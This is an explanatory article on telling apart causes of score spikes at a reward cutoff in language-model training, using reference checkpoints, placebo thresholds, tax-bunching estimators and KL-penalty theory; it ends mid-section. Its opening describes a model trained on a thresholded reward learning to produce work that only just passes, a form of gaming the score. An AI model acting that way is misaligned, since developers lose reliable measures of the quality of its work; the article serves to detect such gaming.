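# Reference-model and placebo-threshold tests for spikes in AI score distributions

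## Score bunching and why one distribution cannot explain it

Score bunching is a pile-up of results at one score. In AI training, developers sometimes reward a language model for reaching a set score, and a pile-up at that score may mean that training has taught the model to produce work that just passes. The same pile-up can have causes unrelated to the reward. Reference-model and placebo-threshold tests are two ways to tell these explanations apart.

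Suppose a developer trains a model to write short reports. A second model reads each report and gives it a mark out of 100, and the developer pays a reward for every mark of 80 or more. After training, the developer marks 10,000 fresh reports in the same way and plots how many received each mark. Near the pass mark most bars stand at about 300 reports, but the bar at 80 stands at 900. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

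A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large body of writing to produce a base model. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to make the base model useful, and it often includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded kinds of output become more likely. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and can run them again months later.

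People often confuse the score with the reward. The score is the number given to one output, here the mark out of 100. The scorer that gives it can be an ordinary program, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or, as in the example, a judging model. The reward is what the training algorithm receives. In the example it is 1 for a score of 80 or above and 0 below, so reports scoring 80 and 97 get the same reward, while a report scoring 79 gets none. This is a thresholded reward, and the score at which it jumps is the cutoff.

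Bunching, or a spike, means that more outputs score at or just above a given value than one would expect from the surrounding distribution. Bunching at the cutoff is benign if it would occur even with no reward attached to the cutoff, as when a judging model habitually gives 80 to any decent report. To explain the tall bar, we therefore need to know whether it would exist if the developer had not put the reward at 80. The reward may also be only a partial cause, since it may have enlarged a spike that was already there.

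### Bunching in tax records and elections

Economists studied this problem long before anyone trained a model against a cutoff. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) examined US tax returns near the incomes where the marginal tax rate changes. If people respond to tax rates, some should end up at exactly those incomes. Saez found clear bunching at the first such point of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching where the first income tax bracket begins, and none at any other point. A simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern around the credit, so the spike did not necessarily mean that people had changed how much they worked.

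Kleven's (2016) review, *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the available choices changes, from notches, where their level jumps. Saez studied kinks, above which each additional dollar of income is taxed at a higher rate. At a notch, one more dollar can trigger extra tax on all the income below it. A thresholded reward is a notch because the reward jumps at the cutoff.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), the best-known study of notches, used income tax records from Pakistan, where each bracket applied its own rate to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees, for example, the rate for the self-employed rose by 2.5 percentage points, so crossing that line added about 7,500 rupees to the tax owed. Self-employed people bunched sharply just below every notch, with a drop in numbers just above it, and the bunching was larger where the jump in tax was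 larger. Yet between 50 and 80 percent of the self-employed people in the range just above a notch stayed there, even though earning less would have left them with more money after tax.

Training that rewards a score pushes outputs up from below the cutoff, whereas taxpayers move down to a threshold from above. The spike should therefore be at or just above the cutoff, with any shortage just below it.

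*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) addresses a different problem. Researchers often compare people just above and just below a cutoff as if chance had sorted them, but that comparison fails if people can choose their side. In McCrary's example, a doctor randomly assigns heart patients to waiting rooms A and B, planning to give a drug only to those in A. If some patients learn of the plan and change rooms, room A becomes crowded, which is evidence that they switched.

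His test measures crowding as a jump in the height of the distribution at the cutoff. The analyst draws a histogram with narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff, and smooths it separately on each side. The quantity of interest is

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

where f⁺ is the smoothed height approaching the cutoff from above and f⁻ the height approaching it from below. With no jump, θ is zero. McCrary tried the test on two sets of votes in the United States. The Democratic share of the vote in elections to the House of Representatives showed no detectable jump at 50 percent, as one would expect when thousands of people vote in secret. Roll-call votes inside the House, where members know each other's positions and can bargain, showed strong evidence of manipulation.

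The test works only if the distribution would have been continuous at the cutoff without interference and the interference runs mostly in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers who lower some pupils' marks to make them attend summer school and raise the marks of equally many others to let them avoid it. These changes cancel out, so the test doesn't detect them.

Scores from a judging model are also harder to test because they often come in whole points. A histogram of them has separate bars at 79 and 80, with no scores that get ever closer to 80 from either side. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016), a conference paper on this situation, warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on such data. The test it proposes instead still needs a smoothness condition, now on the heights of the bars.

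### The smooth-curve estimator

A jump at the cutoff does not give the number of extra cases, so economists mostly estimate that number with a procedure that Raj Chetty and three co-authors proposed in 2011. *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs* (Song, 2024) describes how it works. The analyst leaves out a narrow window around the cutoff, fits a flexible curve to the rest of the distribution, and uses the curve to predict the count inside the window. The excess is the actual count minus the prediction.

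Kleven and Waseem's version makes the steps explicit. They first sort the data into small bins, so that bin j has position y_j and count n_j. Then they fit

n_j = β₀ + β₁y_j + β₂y_j² + … + β_p y_j^p + (a separate term for each bin in the window) + error

The first part is a polynomial, a curve that becomes more flexible as its degree p increases. The separate terms fit the counts inside the window, so the spike does not raise the curve. Dropping those terms leaves the predicted count n̂_j for every bin, including those inside the window. Estimated bunching is the sum of n_j − n̂_j over the bins that contain the spike. Kleven and Waseem estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly reshuffling the errors of the fit, re-estimating the bunching, and measuring how much the estimate varies.

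For the 10,000 reports, suppose the bars outside the window are about 300 high. The curve then predicts 300 reports at 80, so the estimated excess is 900 − 300 = 600 reports, or twice the predicted height. Many spikes in the Pakistani data were far larger. Among self-employed people who did not report in even thousands, Kleven and Waseem estimated the excess at 16 to 44 times the height of the curve.

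The method rests on two assumptions, which the World Bank's primer *Ready, Set, Bunch!* sets out separately. The first is that cases move in only one direction and not very far, so the distribution outside the window is undisturbed. For a thresholded reward, the single direction is plausible, but the short distance is less so, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's work across the board and shift the whole distribution, including the part outside the window. The second is that the undisturbed distribution is "well-behaved", which in practice means a smooth curve through the cutoff. *Ready, Set, Bunch!* notes that this assumption may be fairly strong.

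### One equation with two unknowns

The most serious objection to the estimator concerns that second assumption. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, start from the equation that links a spike to its cause. In simplified notation, for a kink at income K,

B = ∫ f₀(y) dy, taken from K to K + Δ

Here B is the share of people at the kink, which the analyst can count. Δ is the distance that the furthest of them moved, which measures how responsive people are. f₀ is the distribution of incomes that would have existed without the kink. Nobody can observe f₀ between K and K + Δ, because the people who would have had those incomes have moved to K. A spike of a given size could come from people moving a long way across a range where few would have been, or a short way across a range where many would have been.

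Economists measure responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage change in reported income when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. Blomquist and colleagues prove that if an income distribution has a spike at a kink and meets mild regularity conditions beside it, then for any positive elasticity, some distribution of tastes reproduces the data exactly. They draw three such distributions, for elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. All three are smooth and yield exactly the same incomes, so more data from the same tax schedule would not show which elasticity is correct.

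The report-writing model presents the same problem in simpler form. Write b for the number of reports that would have scored 80 without the reward there, and r for the number that the reward added. The chart gives

b + r = 900

and nothing else. If b is 300, the reward produced two thirds of the bar. If the judging model was already handing out 80s freely and b is 850, the reward produced 50 reports. Both histories end in the same chart.

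Economists can still draw one conclusion from a single distribution. Blomquist and colleagues note that if tastes vary smoothly across people, a spike at a kink shows that people respond to the tax rate, though not how strongly. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, likewise treats bunching as compelling evidence of some response, provided that the distribution would have been smooth under a smooth schedule. This assumption is often reasonable for incomes but much harder to believe for scores, because the scorer itself may be biased toward certain numbers. The objection is therefore more serious here than in tax research, since without smoothness the analyst cannot infer from a spike that an effect exists, let alone estimate its size.

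*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) examines what earlier researchers assumed about the density in the hidden stretch. Saez's calculation in effect takes it to be a straight line, and the derivation by Chetty and his co-authors takes it to be flat. Neither assumption can be checked, because the data do not cover that stretch. The choice of assumption can change the estimate considerably. For self-employed married taxpayers, Saez's approach gives an elasticity of 0.77, while a model that uses information about each household gives 0.55. A looser assumption, which only limits how steep the density may be, gives a lower bound of 0.48. For self-employed unmarried taxpayers, the estimates were similar across methods. Song found that even the degree of the polynomial can change the estimate. On Saez's data for married filers, the conventional procedure gave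 0.44 with degree 7 and 0.30 with degree 10.

The World Bank primer suggests that trying more flexible curves may help test the smoothness assumption, and Bertanha and colleagues also recommend routinely comparing methods. This is good practice, but it can't detect an error that all the curves share. If the judging model had always given 80 more often than nearby scores, every smooth curve drawn through the neighbouring bars would miss this by about the same amount, and their agreement would make the result look robust.

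Bertanha and colleagues prove that if the cutoff is a notch, it can reveal the elasticity without any assumed shape for the hidden distribution. A notch should leave an empty stretch beside the cutoff, and the width of that stretch depends on how responsive people are. The proof assumes a particular formula for people's preferences and perfect control over where they land. Kleven and Waseem found no empty stretches in Pakistan. A language model is even less likely to produce one, because its outputs vary at random between attempts, so some will land at 78 or 79 however strongly training favoured 80. There is also no accepted formula to use in place of the taxpayer's preferences.

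The analyst needs a value for b that does not come from fitting a curve to the trained model's own score distribution. The reference-model test gets it from an earlier checkpoint that has not yet trained on the thresholded reward. The analyst gives this checkpoint the same tasks, applies the same scorer and measures how much of the spike at 80 was already there. The placebo-threshold test uses other scores. The analyst checks whether similar spikes appear at scores that never had a reward threshold, and whether the spike moves to 70 when a separate training run sets the threshold there.

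The combined method draws on economics and machine learning. Bunching researchers have long made informal comparisons with a reference distribution, and Goff found them in two thirds of the 27 published papers he examined. The saved checkpoints and repeatable training runs come from machine learning. A developer with enough computing power can move the cutoff and train the model again, while a tax researcher has to wait for a government to move a threshold.

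## Where spikes come from without optimization

Several ordinary features of scoring can put a spike at the cutoff even if no model has trained on a thresholded reward. Most of them also produce the spike in the scores of the reference model (the earlier checkpoint) and leave it in the same place when the developer moves the cutoff. A few don't follow this pattern, and an analyst unaware of them may wrongly blame training.

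### Round numbers and favorite numbers

Judging models use some numbers more than others, much as people do when they estimate the size of a crowd. A heap is a score that a scorer over-uses regardless of where the cutoff lies. Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) noticed this pattern in *CBEVAL* while studying something else. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose between two stocks, and varied the percentage of the time that one of them made a loss. The model's probability of choosing a particular stock should have fallen steadily as that percentage rose, but it peaked at multiples of 10.

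A model then graded 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and 65 was the most common, as it was on the other datasets tested. The paper charts the grades without giving counts, so the size of these clusters is uncertain, and the most common grade may differ for newer judges.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the numbers from the quality of the answers by keeping the answers, criteria and judge fixed and changing only the scale. The main comparison covered thirteen scales, from the usual 0 to 100 to unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48, and further scales were added to study the effect of the endpoints. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, both wrote and judged the answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum to 78.9 percent of 2,284 answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most frequent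 score was 7.0 rather than the maximum, and it gave 7.0 to 58.5 percent of them.

To compare scales, Kim and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100. A 7.0 on the second scale becomes

100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80

A developer who used this scale with a pass mark of 80 would find more than half of the answers at exactly that score before any training. Odd endpoints don't always cause this problem. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often answered 2.0, which is so close to the maximum that the converted scores were barely affected.

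Judges also differ greatly in how much their scores depend on the scale. On two sets of difficult exam questions, Kim and colleagues compared scores on the 0-to-5 scale with scores on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale. The converted scores differed by more than 10 points in 5.3 percent of cases for the judge Qwen3.7-Plus and in 99.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model. The analyst should therefore score both checkpoints with the same judge on the same scale.

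It is even possible to measure a judge's number preference without giving it anything to grade. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked judges for random integers on the scoring scale, using ten wordings of the request, and averaged the probability of each number. An unbiased judge would make all numbers equally likely. The correction for number y is

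B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

where U(y) is the equal share and P(y) the measured probability. Adding a multiple of B(y) to the judge's internal score for y makes over-used numbers less likely when it grades real text.

In the version that also described the grading task, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings across five judges from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. It barely helped for chatbot answers. Correcting for a preference unrelated to grading should not produce these gains, so the random numbers seem to capture part of the bias, at least on these scales of five or six points, which are too short to reveal a preference for multiples of 5.

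If a heap at 80 comes from the judge's preference for certain numbers, the reference model's scores should have it too, provided that enough of its outputs score near 80. The heap should also stay at 80 when the developer moves the reward cutoff to 73. Moving the cutoff to 70 would be less informative, because 70 probably has a heap too. This assumes that the judge stays the same, which may not be true if the model in training is also the judge, since post-training can create number preferences. Rounding may also leave shortages on both sides of the heap, as a judge turns 79s and 81s into 80s, whereas a thresholded reward should leave a shortage only below the cutoff.

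The heap may move, however, if the judge's prompt states the pass mark. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On one set of mathematics problems with the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 results fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. Since one instruction can shift so many scores, stating the pass mark might also shift the heap toward it. The analyst can test whether the judge is causing a spike by changing the pass mark in the prompt, rescoring the same outputs, and seeing whether the spike moves.

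### Scores with few possible values

Many scorers can give only a few scores. A program that runs ten tests on a piece of code and reports the percentage passed can give 70 or 80 but never 79. Suppose a model's code passes each test independently with a probability of 0.7. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 2,668 will score 70 and about 2,335 will score 80. A test for a spike at 80 should compare it with 70, the next possible score down, because comparing it with 79 would make it look like an enormous spike.

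Rubrics, which add up points for separate requirements, can create heaps in another way. If one requirement is worth 20 points out of 100 and hardly any report meets it, reports that meet all the others will score exactly 80. Rounded test statistics in published research cause a related problem.

An audit of an AI safety tool provides a real example of a formula that does this. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate for AI agents that change bookings and orders by calling software tools. Before a call goes through, the gate looks for a plan that would undo it. Each step of the plan gets a score according to its type:

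- A step that exactly reverses the action scores w, a weight of at most 1 that expresses the rule-writer's confidence.
- A step that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A step that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores w × (1 − loss).
- An action that nobody can reverse scores 0.

The score of the whole plan is that of its weakest step, and the gate admits plans scoring at least 0.80. Across six agents and three kinds of customer service, the 979 admitted plans had only four different scores:

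| Plan score | Admitted plans | Share | Type of weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 372 | 38.0% | Exact reversal |
| 0.990 | 291 | 29.7% | Reversal under a condition |
| 0.855 | 211 | 21.6% | Reversal with a smaller loss |
| 0.810 | 105 | 10.7% | Reversal with a larger loss |

The 105 plans at 0.810 are just above the threshold because their score is the product of two fixed numbers. A weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, for instance, would give 0.81, although the paper doesn't list the two separately. Every plan whose weakest step has those values gets the same score, whatever its other steps are. One would also expect a spike there if the agents had learned to clear the threshold narrowly, but Kang and colleagues did not train them.

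In a separate run, Kang and colleagues also logged candidate plans below the threshold. The results show that simply comparing neighboring score ranges would fail badly here. In 19 percent of the airline decisions, the best candidate scored at least 0.80 but less than 0.85. Almost no decisions had a best candidate between 0.70 and 0.80. A test for a jump at 0.80 would report very strong bunching, but the jump arises because the formula produces almost no scores in the lower range.

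Scores of this kind should take the same values in the reference model and keep them when the cutoff moves, although the count at each value may change if the trained model chooses different actions. Kang and colleagues recounted their admitted plans under higher thresholds. At 0.81 all 979 still qualify, and slightly above it the whole group of 105 drops out. The recount assumes that the agents would have proposed the same plans under a stricter gate, but the scores could not have changed, because the rule-writer had fixed the weights.

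Because so few scores are possible, the analyst must also track a particular score rather than "the first bar above the cutoff". If the cutoff rose to 0.83, the first bar above it would be the 211 plans at 0.855. The spike would seem to have moved with the cutoff and doubled in size, even though the plans and their scores had not changed.

### Ceilings and clipping

Scores also pile up at the end of a scale. Some scoring programs clip, replacing any result above the maximum with the maximum. Judging models can have a similar ceiling without clipping.

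In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used much of the scale. Two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family put most of their scores near 10, and the larger one did so more strongly. This pile-up came from the Qwen3 judges rather than the quality of the solutions, because the researchers had selected four correct and five incorrect model-written solutions for each problem, and the instructions reserved a 10 for solutions that were completely correct and rigorous.

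Kim and colleagues' result on the 0-to-5 scale is harder to interpret, since many of the answers were probably correct and deserved the maximum.

Checking how well a judge ranks answers may not reveal a ceiling, so the analyst also has to look at the score distribution. Son and colleagues measured how reliably each judge scored correct solutions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The larger Qwen3 judge scored 69.5 and the larger GPT-OSS judge 71.4, although their score distributions looked completely different.

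A ceiling matters most when the cutoff is at or near the top, for example when only 10 out of 10 earns the reward. The reference model should also have a pile-up there if its outputs are good enough, and the pile-up should stay at the top when the cutoff moves down. But its size depends on how good the outputs are overall. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the scorer reports everything above 100 as 100. If average quality rises from 80 in the reference model to 90 in the trained model, the share of outputs at the maximum rises from 2.3 to 15.9 percent. Training without any cutoff could cause this sevenfold increase.

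A developer might instead clip scores at the cutoff itself, recording every score above a pass mark of 80 as 80 so that higher scores earn no extra credit. The resulting spike would move with the pass mark, because the recording rule depends on that mark. The spike is easy to recognize because no recorded scores lie above the cutoff, and the original scores show where those outputs belong.

### Two humps in reward-model scores

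Reward models usually give decimal scores on a continuous scale, so a bias toward round numbers is less of a concern, but their scores can still form clusters. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) had a language model, TÜLU3-8B-SFT, write 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics problems. The scores for each problem formed two humps, even though TÜLU3-8B-SFT had not yet been optimized against the reward model that scored its answers. They observed this pattern with all three reward models they used.

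They suspect that it comes from the way developers train reward models. The training data consist of pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

where r_a and r_b are the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed preferences more probable, which pulls the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. Faria and Smith did not test this explanation. For mathematics there is also a simpler one, that answers are either right or wrong and a competent reward model separates them. In that case, scores for essays might have less distinct humps.

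A hump is much wider than a spike at a single score, but the two are easy to confuse when the cutoff lies on the hump's rising side, because the distribution then climbs just where the reward begins. A smooth curve that isn't flexible enough to follow both humps may make part of the upper one look like excess. If the humps are the cause, the reference model's scores will show them on the same problems, and they won't move when the cutoff does.

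Ordinary optimization can enlarge the upper hump, as a derivation by Faria and Smith demonstrates. They consider a model that seeks higher reward, with no threshold, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. If p(r) is the original distribution of scores, the ideal result of this optimization is

π(r) ∝ p(r) × exp(r/β)

A smaller β means stronger pressure toward high scores. When p(r) is a mixture of two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, π(r) is also a mixture of two bell curves with the same widths. Each mean rises by σᵢ²/β. Each curve's share of the outputs is multiplied by exp(μᵢ/β + σᵢ²/2β²), and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one.

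Suppose the lower hump is centered at 60 and holds 70 percent of the outputs, while the upper one is centered at 82 and holds 30 percent. Both have a standard deviation of 5, and β is 25. Each center then moves up by one point. The ratio of the upper share to the lower is multiplied by exp(22/25), or about 2.4, so the upper hump ends up with 51 percent of the outputs. If the pass mark is 80, an analyst could mistake this increase for an effect of the pass mark, although the reward had no cutoff. However, the growth would extend across the whole upper hump, with no jump at 80.

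### Filters at the cutoff

Filtering is the most deceptive of these causes because it can imitate the effect of a thresholded reward in both tests. If someone discards all outputs below a cutoff c, the remaining distribution starts abruptly at c. Let f(s) be the original share of outputs with score s. After filtering, the share is

g(s) = f(s) / P(score ≥ c) for s ≥ c, and 0 below c

Suppose a trained model writes 10,000 reports and the pass mark is 80. 300 reports score 79, 300 score 80, and 3,700 score higher. If the developer keeps only the 4,000 that pass, there are still 300 reports at 80, but their share of the total rises from 3 to 7.5 percent, and none remain at 79. An analyst who compares these reports with unfiltered ones from a reference model will see a much larger share at the pass mark, even if the two models are identical.

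Moving the cutoff doesn't expose the problem. When the developer lowers the filter to 70, it also keeps reports with scores from 70 to 79, so the distribution starts at 70. The edge moves with the cutoff even though the model is the same and may have written the same 10,000 reports.

The POLAR table above also has this defect, since it includes only plans that the gate had already admitted. Its lack of scores below 0.80 is not evidence of what the agents proposed. In the separate run, which is more informative, 29.3 percent of the 996 decisions with at least one candidate plan had no candidate that reached 0.80, and nearly all of those had none that reached 0.70 either. Kang and colleagues warn against combining the two sets of counts because they come from different runs.

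Retries can make the pile-up steeper than a simple filter does, again without the model learning anything. Suppose a system generates reports for each task until one scores at least 80, and saves only that one. On a hard task, where scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, about 2 percent of reports pass, with an average score of about 84. On an easy task, where scores average 85 with the same standard deviation, 69 percent pass, with an average of about 90. Without retries, a filter would keep about thirty times as many reports from the easy task as from the hard one. With retries, each task contributes one report, so narrow passes from hard tasks make up a much larger share of the chart.

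Best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, also changes the distribution without training. For a continuous score, Faria and Smith give the resulting distribution as n × F(r)^(n−1) × p(r), where F(r) is the share of the original outputs scoring r or less. The selection shifts scores upward but creates no edge at any cutoff.

To detect a filter, the analyst should ask for every output the model produced, including failed attempts, with the scores from before any selection. The output count should match the number of attempts in the generation log. If a filter was the whole cause, the bars below 80 will reappear and the edge will vanish. If training pushed reports up to the cutoff, the excess at 80 will remain.

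Sometimes only the filtered outputs survive. A complete absence of scores below the cutoff is a sign of this, since even successful training should leave some outputs short of it. A plain filter also raises the share of every score above the cutoff by the same factor, 2.5 in the example, while a true spike is concentrated near the cutoff. If the developer still has the checkpoint, it is better to rerun it on the same tasks with the filter and retries off, and save every output.

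## What a threshold reward does to a score distribution

In the standard theory of training with a thresholded reward, the reward multiplies the probability of every passing score on a given task by the same factor. The distribution jumps at the cutoff, but scores just above it gain proportionally no more than scores far above it, so the reward alone does not teach a model to aim for the cutoff. A peak there requires something else, such as a mixture of easy and hard tasks or a penalty on high scores.

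### The penalty for leaving the reference model

If training maximized only the reward, the theory could not predict the shape of the distribution above the cutoff c. A model whose reports all score exactly c earns an average reward of 1, as does one whose reports all score c + 15. Infinitely many distributions achieve this maximum, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

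Developers often break the tie with a KL penalty, a charge for departing from the reference model. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model writes output y, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference model does. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favors outputs that the reference model rarely writes. Training then maximizes

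average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximizes this quantity:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Faria and Smith's formula for reward-model scores is the special case where the reward is the score.

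*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by considering a small increase in π(y). Per unit of probability, this adds r(y) to the expected reward and β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) to the penalty. At the maximum, the difference between these must be the same for all outputs, because otherwise shifting probability from one to another would improve the total. So log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

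The reward therefore affects an output only through the factor exp(r(y)/β), so two outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

### The step for a single prompt

Consider a 0/1 reward with its cutoff at c, on a single prompt (the text that sets the model a task). Let p be the reference pass rate, the share of the reference model's outputs that reach c. Failing outputs make up a share 1 − p and keep a weight of 1, while passing outputs make up a share p and get a weight of exp(1/β). Hence

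Z = 1 − p + p × exp(1/β)

The density ratio D(s) is the trained model's share of outputs at score s divided by the reference model's share at the same score. All outputs with the same score earn the same reward, so

D(s) = 1/Z for s < c, and exp(1/β)/Z for s ≥ c

The density ratio is a step function of the score, with one value below the cutoff and a higher one above it. Suppose exp(1/β) is 9, so β is about 0.46. On a hard prompt with p = 0.1, Z is 1.8, and the density ratio is 0.56 below the cutoff and 5 above it. The pass rate rises from 10 to 50 percent. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, Z is 8.2, and the two values are 0.12 and 1.10. The pass rate rises only from 90 to about 99 percent, and the density above the cutoff increases little because most outputs already passed.

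The step multiplies a heap at c by the same factor as every other passing score. Suppose a judging model favors c, so that the reference model has three times as many outputs there as at neighboring scores. The trained model will still have three times as many outputs at c as just above it, but 27 times as many as just below. An analyst who compares c only with the scores below it might wrongly conclude that training had created a huge spike.

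Even with a smooth reference distribution, a score histogram can make training appear to favor scores just above the cutoff c. On a hard prompt, most reference outputs fail, and the distribution is usually already falling as it crosses c. Multiplying the part above c by 5 makes the distribution jump at c and then decline, so the tallest bar is exactly at the cutoff. Only the density ratio shows that training favored no passing score over another.

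As β shrinks, the lower level of the step approaches 0 and the upper level approaches 1/p. A filter that discards every failing output would produce the same values, and Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. Some developers produce it more directly, by training the model to imitate its own successful outputs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes this method and defines its ideal result as the original model's behavior conditional on success. Training can therefore produce nearly the same abrupt start at the cutoff as filtering the saved outputs.

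The flat step does not depend on the exact form of the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reverses the two arguments of the KL divergence and gives the ratio to the reference model as β/(λ − r), where λ is a normalizing constant. This ratio still depends only on the reward, so a 0/1 reward again gives two levels, though at different heights than with the original penalty.

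### Why pooled prompts produce a peak

Analysts rarely have enough outputs to plot each prompt separately, so they combine many prompts in one chart. The density ratio of the combined outputs at score s is an average of the individual prompts' ratios, weighted by each prompt's share of the reference outputs at s. Because those shares change with the score, the combined ratio shows a peak and a dip instead of a flat step.

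Suppose half of the outputs come from hard prompts with p = 0.1 and half from easy ones with p = 0.9. Within each group, reference scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The value of exp(1/β) is again 9.

| Distance from cutoff | Share of reference outputs from hard prompts | Pooled density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points below | 99% | 0.55 |
| 10 points below | 93% | 0.52 |
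| 5 points below | 78% | 0.46 |
| Just below | 50% | 0.34 |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 3.05 |
| 5 points above | 22% | 1.95 |
| 10 points above | 7% | 1.38 |
| 20 points above | 1% | 1.12 |

Above the cutoff, training multiplies the frequency of outputs by 5 for hard prompts but by only 1.10 for easy ones. Hard prompts supply half of the reference outputs just above the cutoff, but easy prompts supply nearly all of them twenty points higher, so the ratio falls as the score rises. Below the cutoff, easy prompts also have the lower multiplier, and they supply a larger share of the outputs close to the cutoff than far below it, so the ratio dips just below the cutoff.

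Out of 10,000 outputs, the reference model would have about 176 per point at the cutoff. The trained model would have about 535 per point at the cutoff, 365 five points above it, and 59 just below it. On each prompt, training multiplied narrow and comfortable passes by the same factor, although a chart of these scores looks as if the model learned to pass narrowly.

In this example, the jump at the cutoff after pooling is 3.05/0.34, or 9, the same as for each prompt alone. More generally, the jump stays at exp(1/β) as long as no prompt's reference distribution has its own jump at c.

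For a given β, Z depends only on p, so the analyst can remove the peak by grouping prompts with the same reference pass rate. Within such a group, the combined ratio is again a flat step, so any peak that remains needs another explanation.

The pass rates provide a second check. Dymetman derives a formula that links β to the pass rate before and after training. If q is the trained model's pass rate, the formula can be rearranged as

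exp(1/β) = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

The right-hand side is an odds ratio, which the analyst can calculate without looking at scores near the cutoff. On the hard prompt, the reference model passes once for every nine failures and the trained model passes as often as it fails, so the odds ratio is 9. If the jump at c on that prompt were 20, something other than the step would have added outputs at the cutoff. This check also works when β is unknown, but only for prompts with the same reference pass rate. In the pooled example, the jump is 9 and no prompt has an extra spike, but the overall pass rate rises from 50 to about 74 percent, an odds ratio of only 2.9.

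### A cost on high scores

A true spike appears within a single prompt if scoring higher brings a penalty. For instance, higher-scoring reports may be longer, and the developer may penalize length. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) combined a pass/fail reward with a length penalty in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* to stop the model from rambling. A second reward, perhaps for brevity or plain wording, can have the same effect if it tends to fall as the score rises.

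Suppose each additional point of score costs k. The reward is then 1 − ks for passing outputs and −ks for failing ones, and the density ratio becomes

D(s) = exp(−ks/β)/Z′ for s < c, and exp((1 − ks)/β)/Z′ for s ≥ c

where Z′ is a new normalizing constant. The ratio still jumps by exp(1/β) at the cutoff, but now falls steadily on both sides of the jump as the score rises. Among passing outputs, training favors those that pass by the smallest margin.

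With exp(1/β) = 9 and a penalty of 0.05 per point, the weight is 9 at the cutoff, 3 at ten points above and 1 at twenty points above. It is also 1 just below the cutoff, where an output incurs almost the same penalty as at the cutoff but gets no reward. The weight rises again further down, to 3 at ten points below and 9 at twenty points below, because scoring 20 points lower reduces the penalty by as much as the reward for passing. A strong penalty can therefore move some outputs to the cutoff and others far below it.

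The width of the spike depends on k/β, where k is the length penalty per point. At the same β, k would have to be about 0.32, nearly a third of the whole reward, for the density ratio to halve within one point. A k of 0.01 would reduce the weight only from 9 to 7.2 over ten points, which an analyst could easily miss in a noisy chart. If the KL penalty were weaker, with β at 0.05, a k of about 0.035 would be enough to halve the ratio within one point.

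The calculation assumes that the penalty depends only on the score. If long and short reports receive similar scores, penalizing length will shorten the reports without pulling their scores toward c. The analyst can check the assumption by plotting length, or whatever else is penalized, against score in the reference model's outputs.

### Steps and smooth rewards

A smooth reward leaves no jump, even if it is centered on the same cutoff. Take a reward that rises along an S-shaped curve:

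r(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − c)/5))

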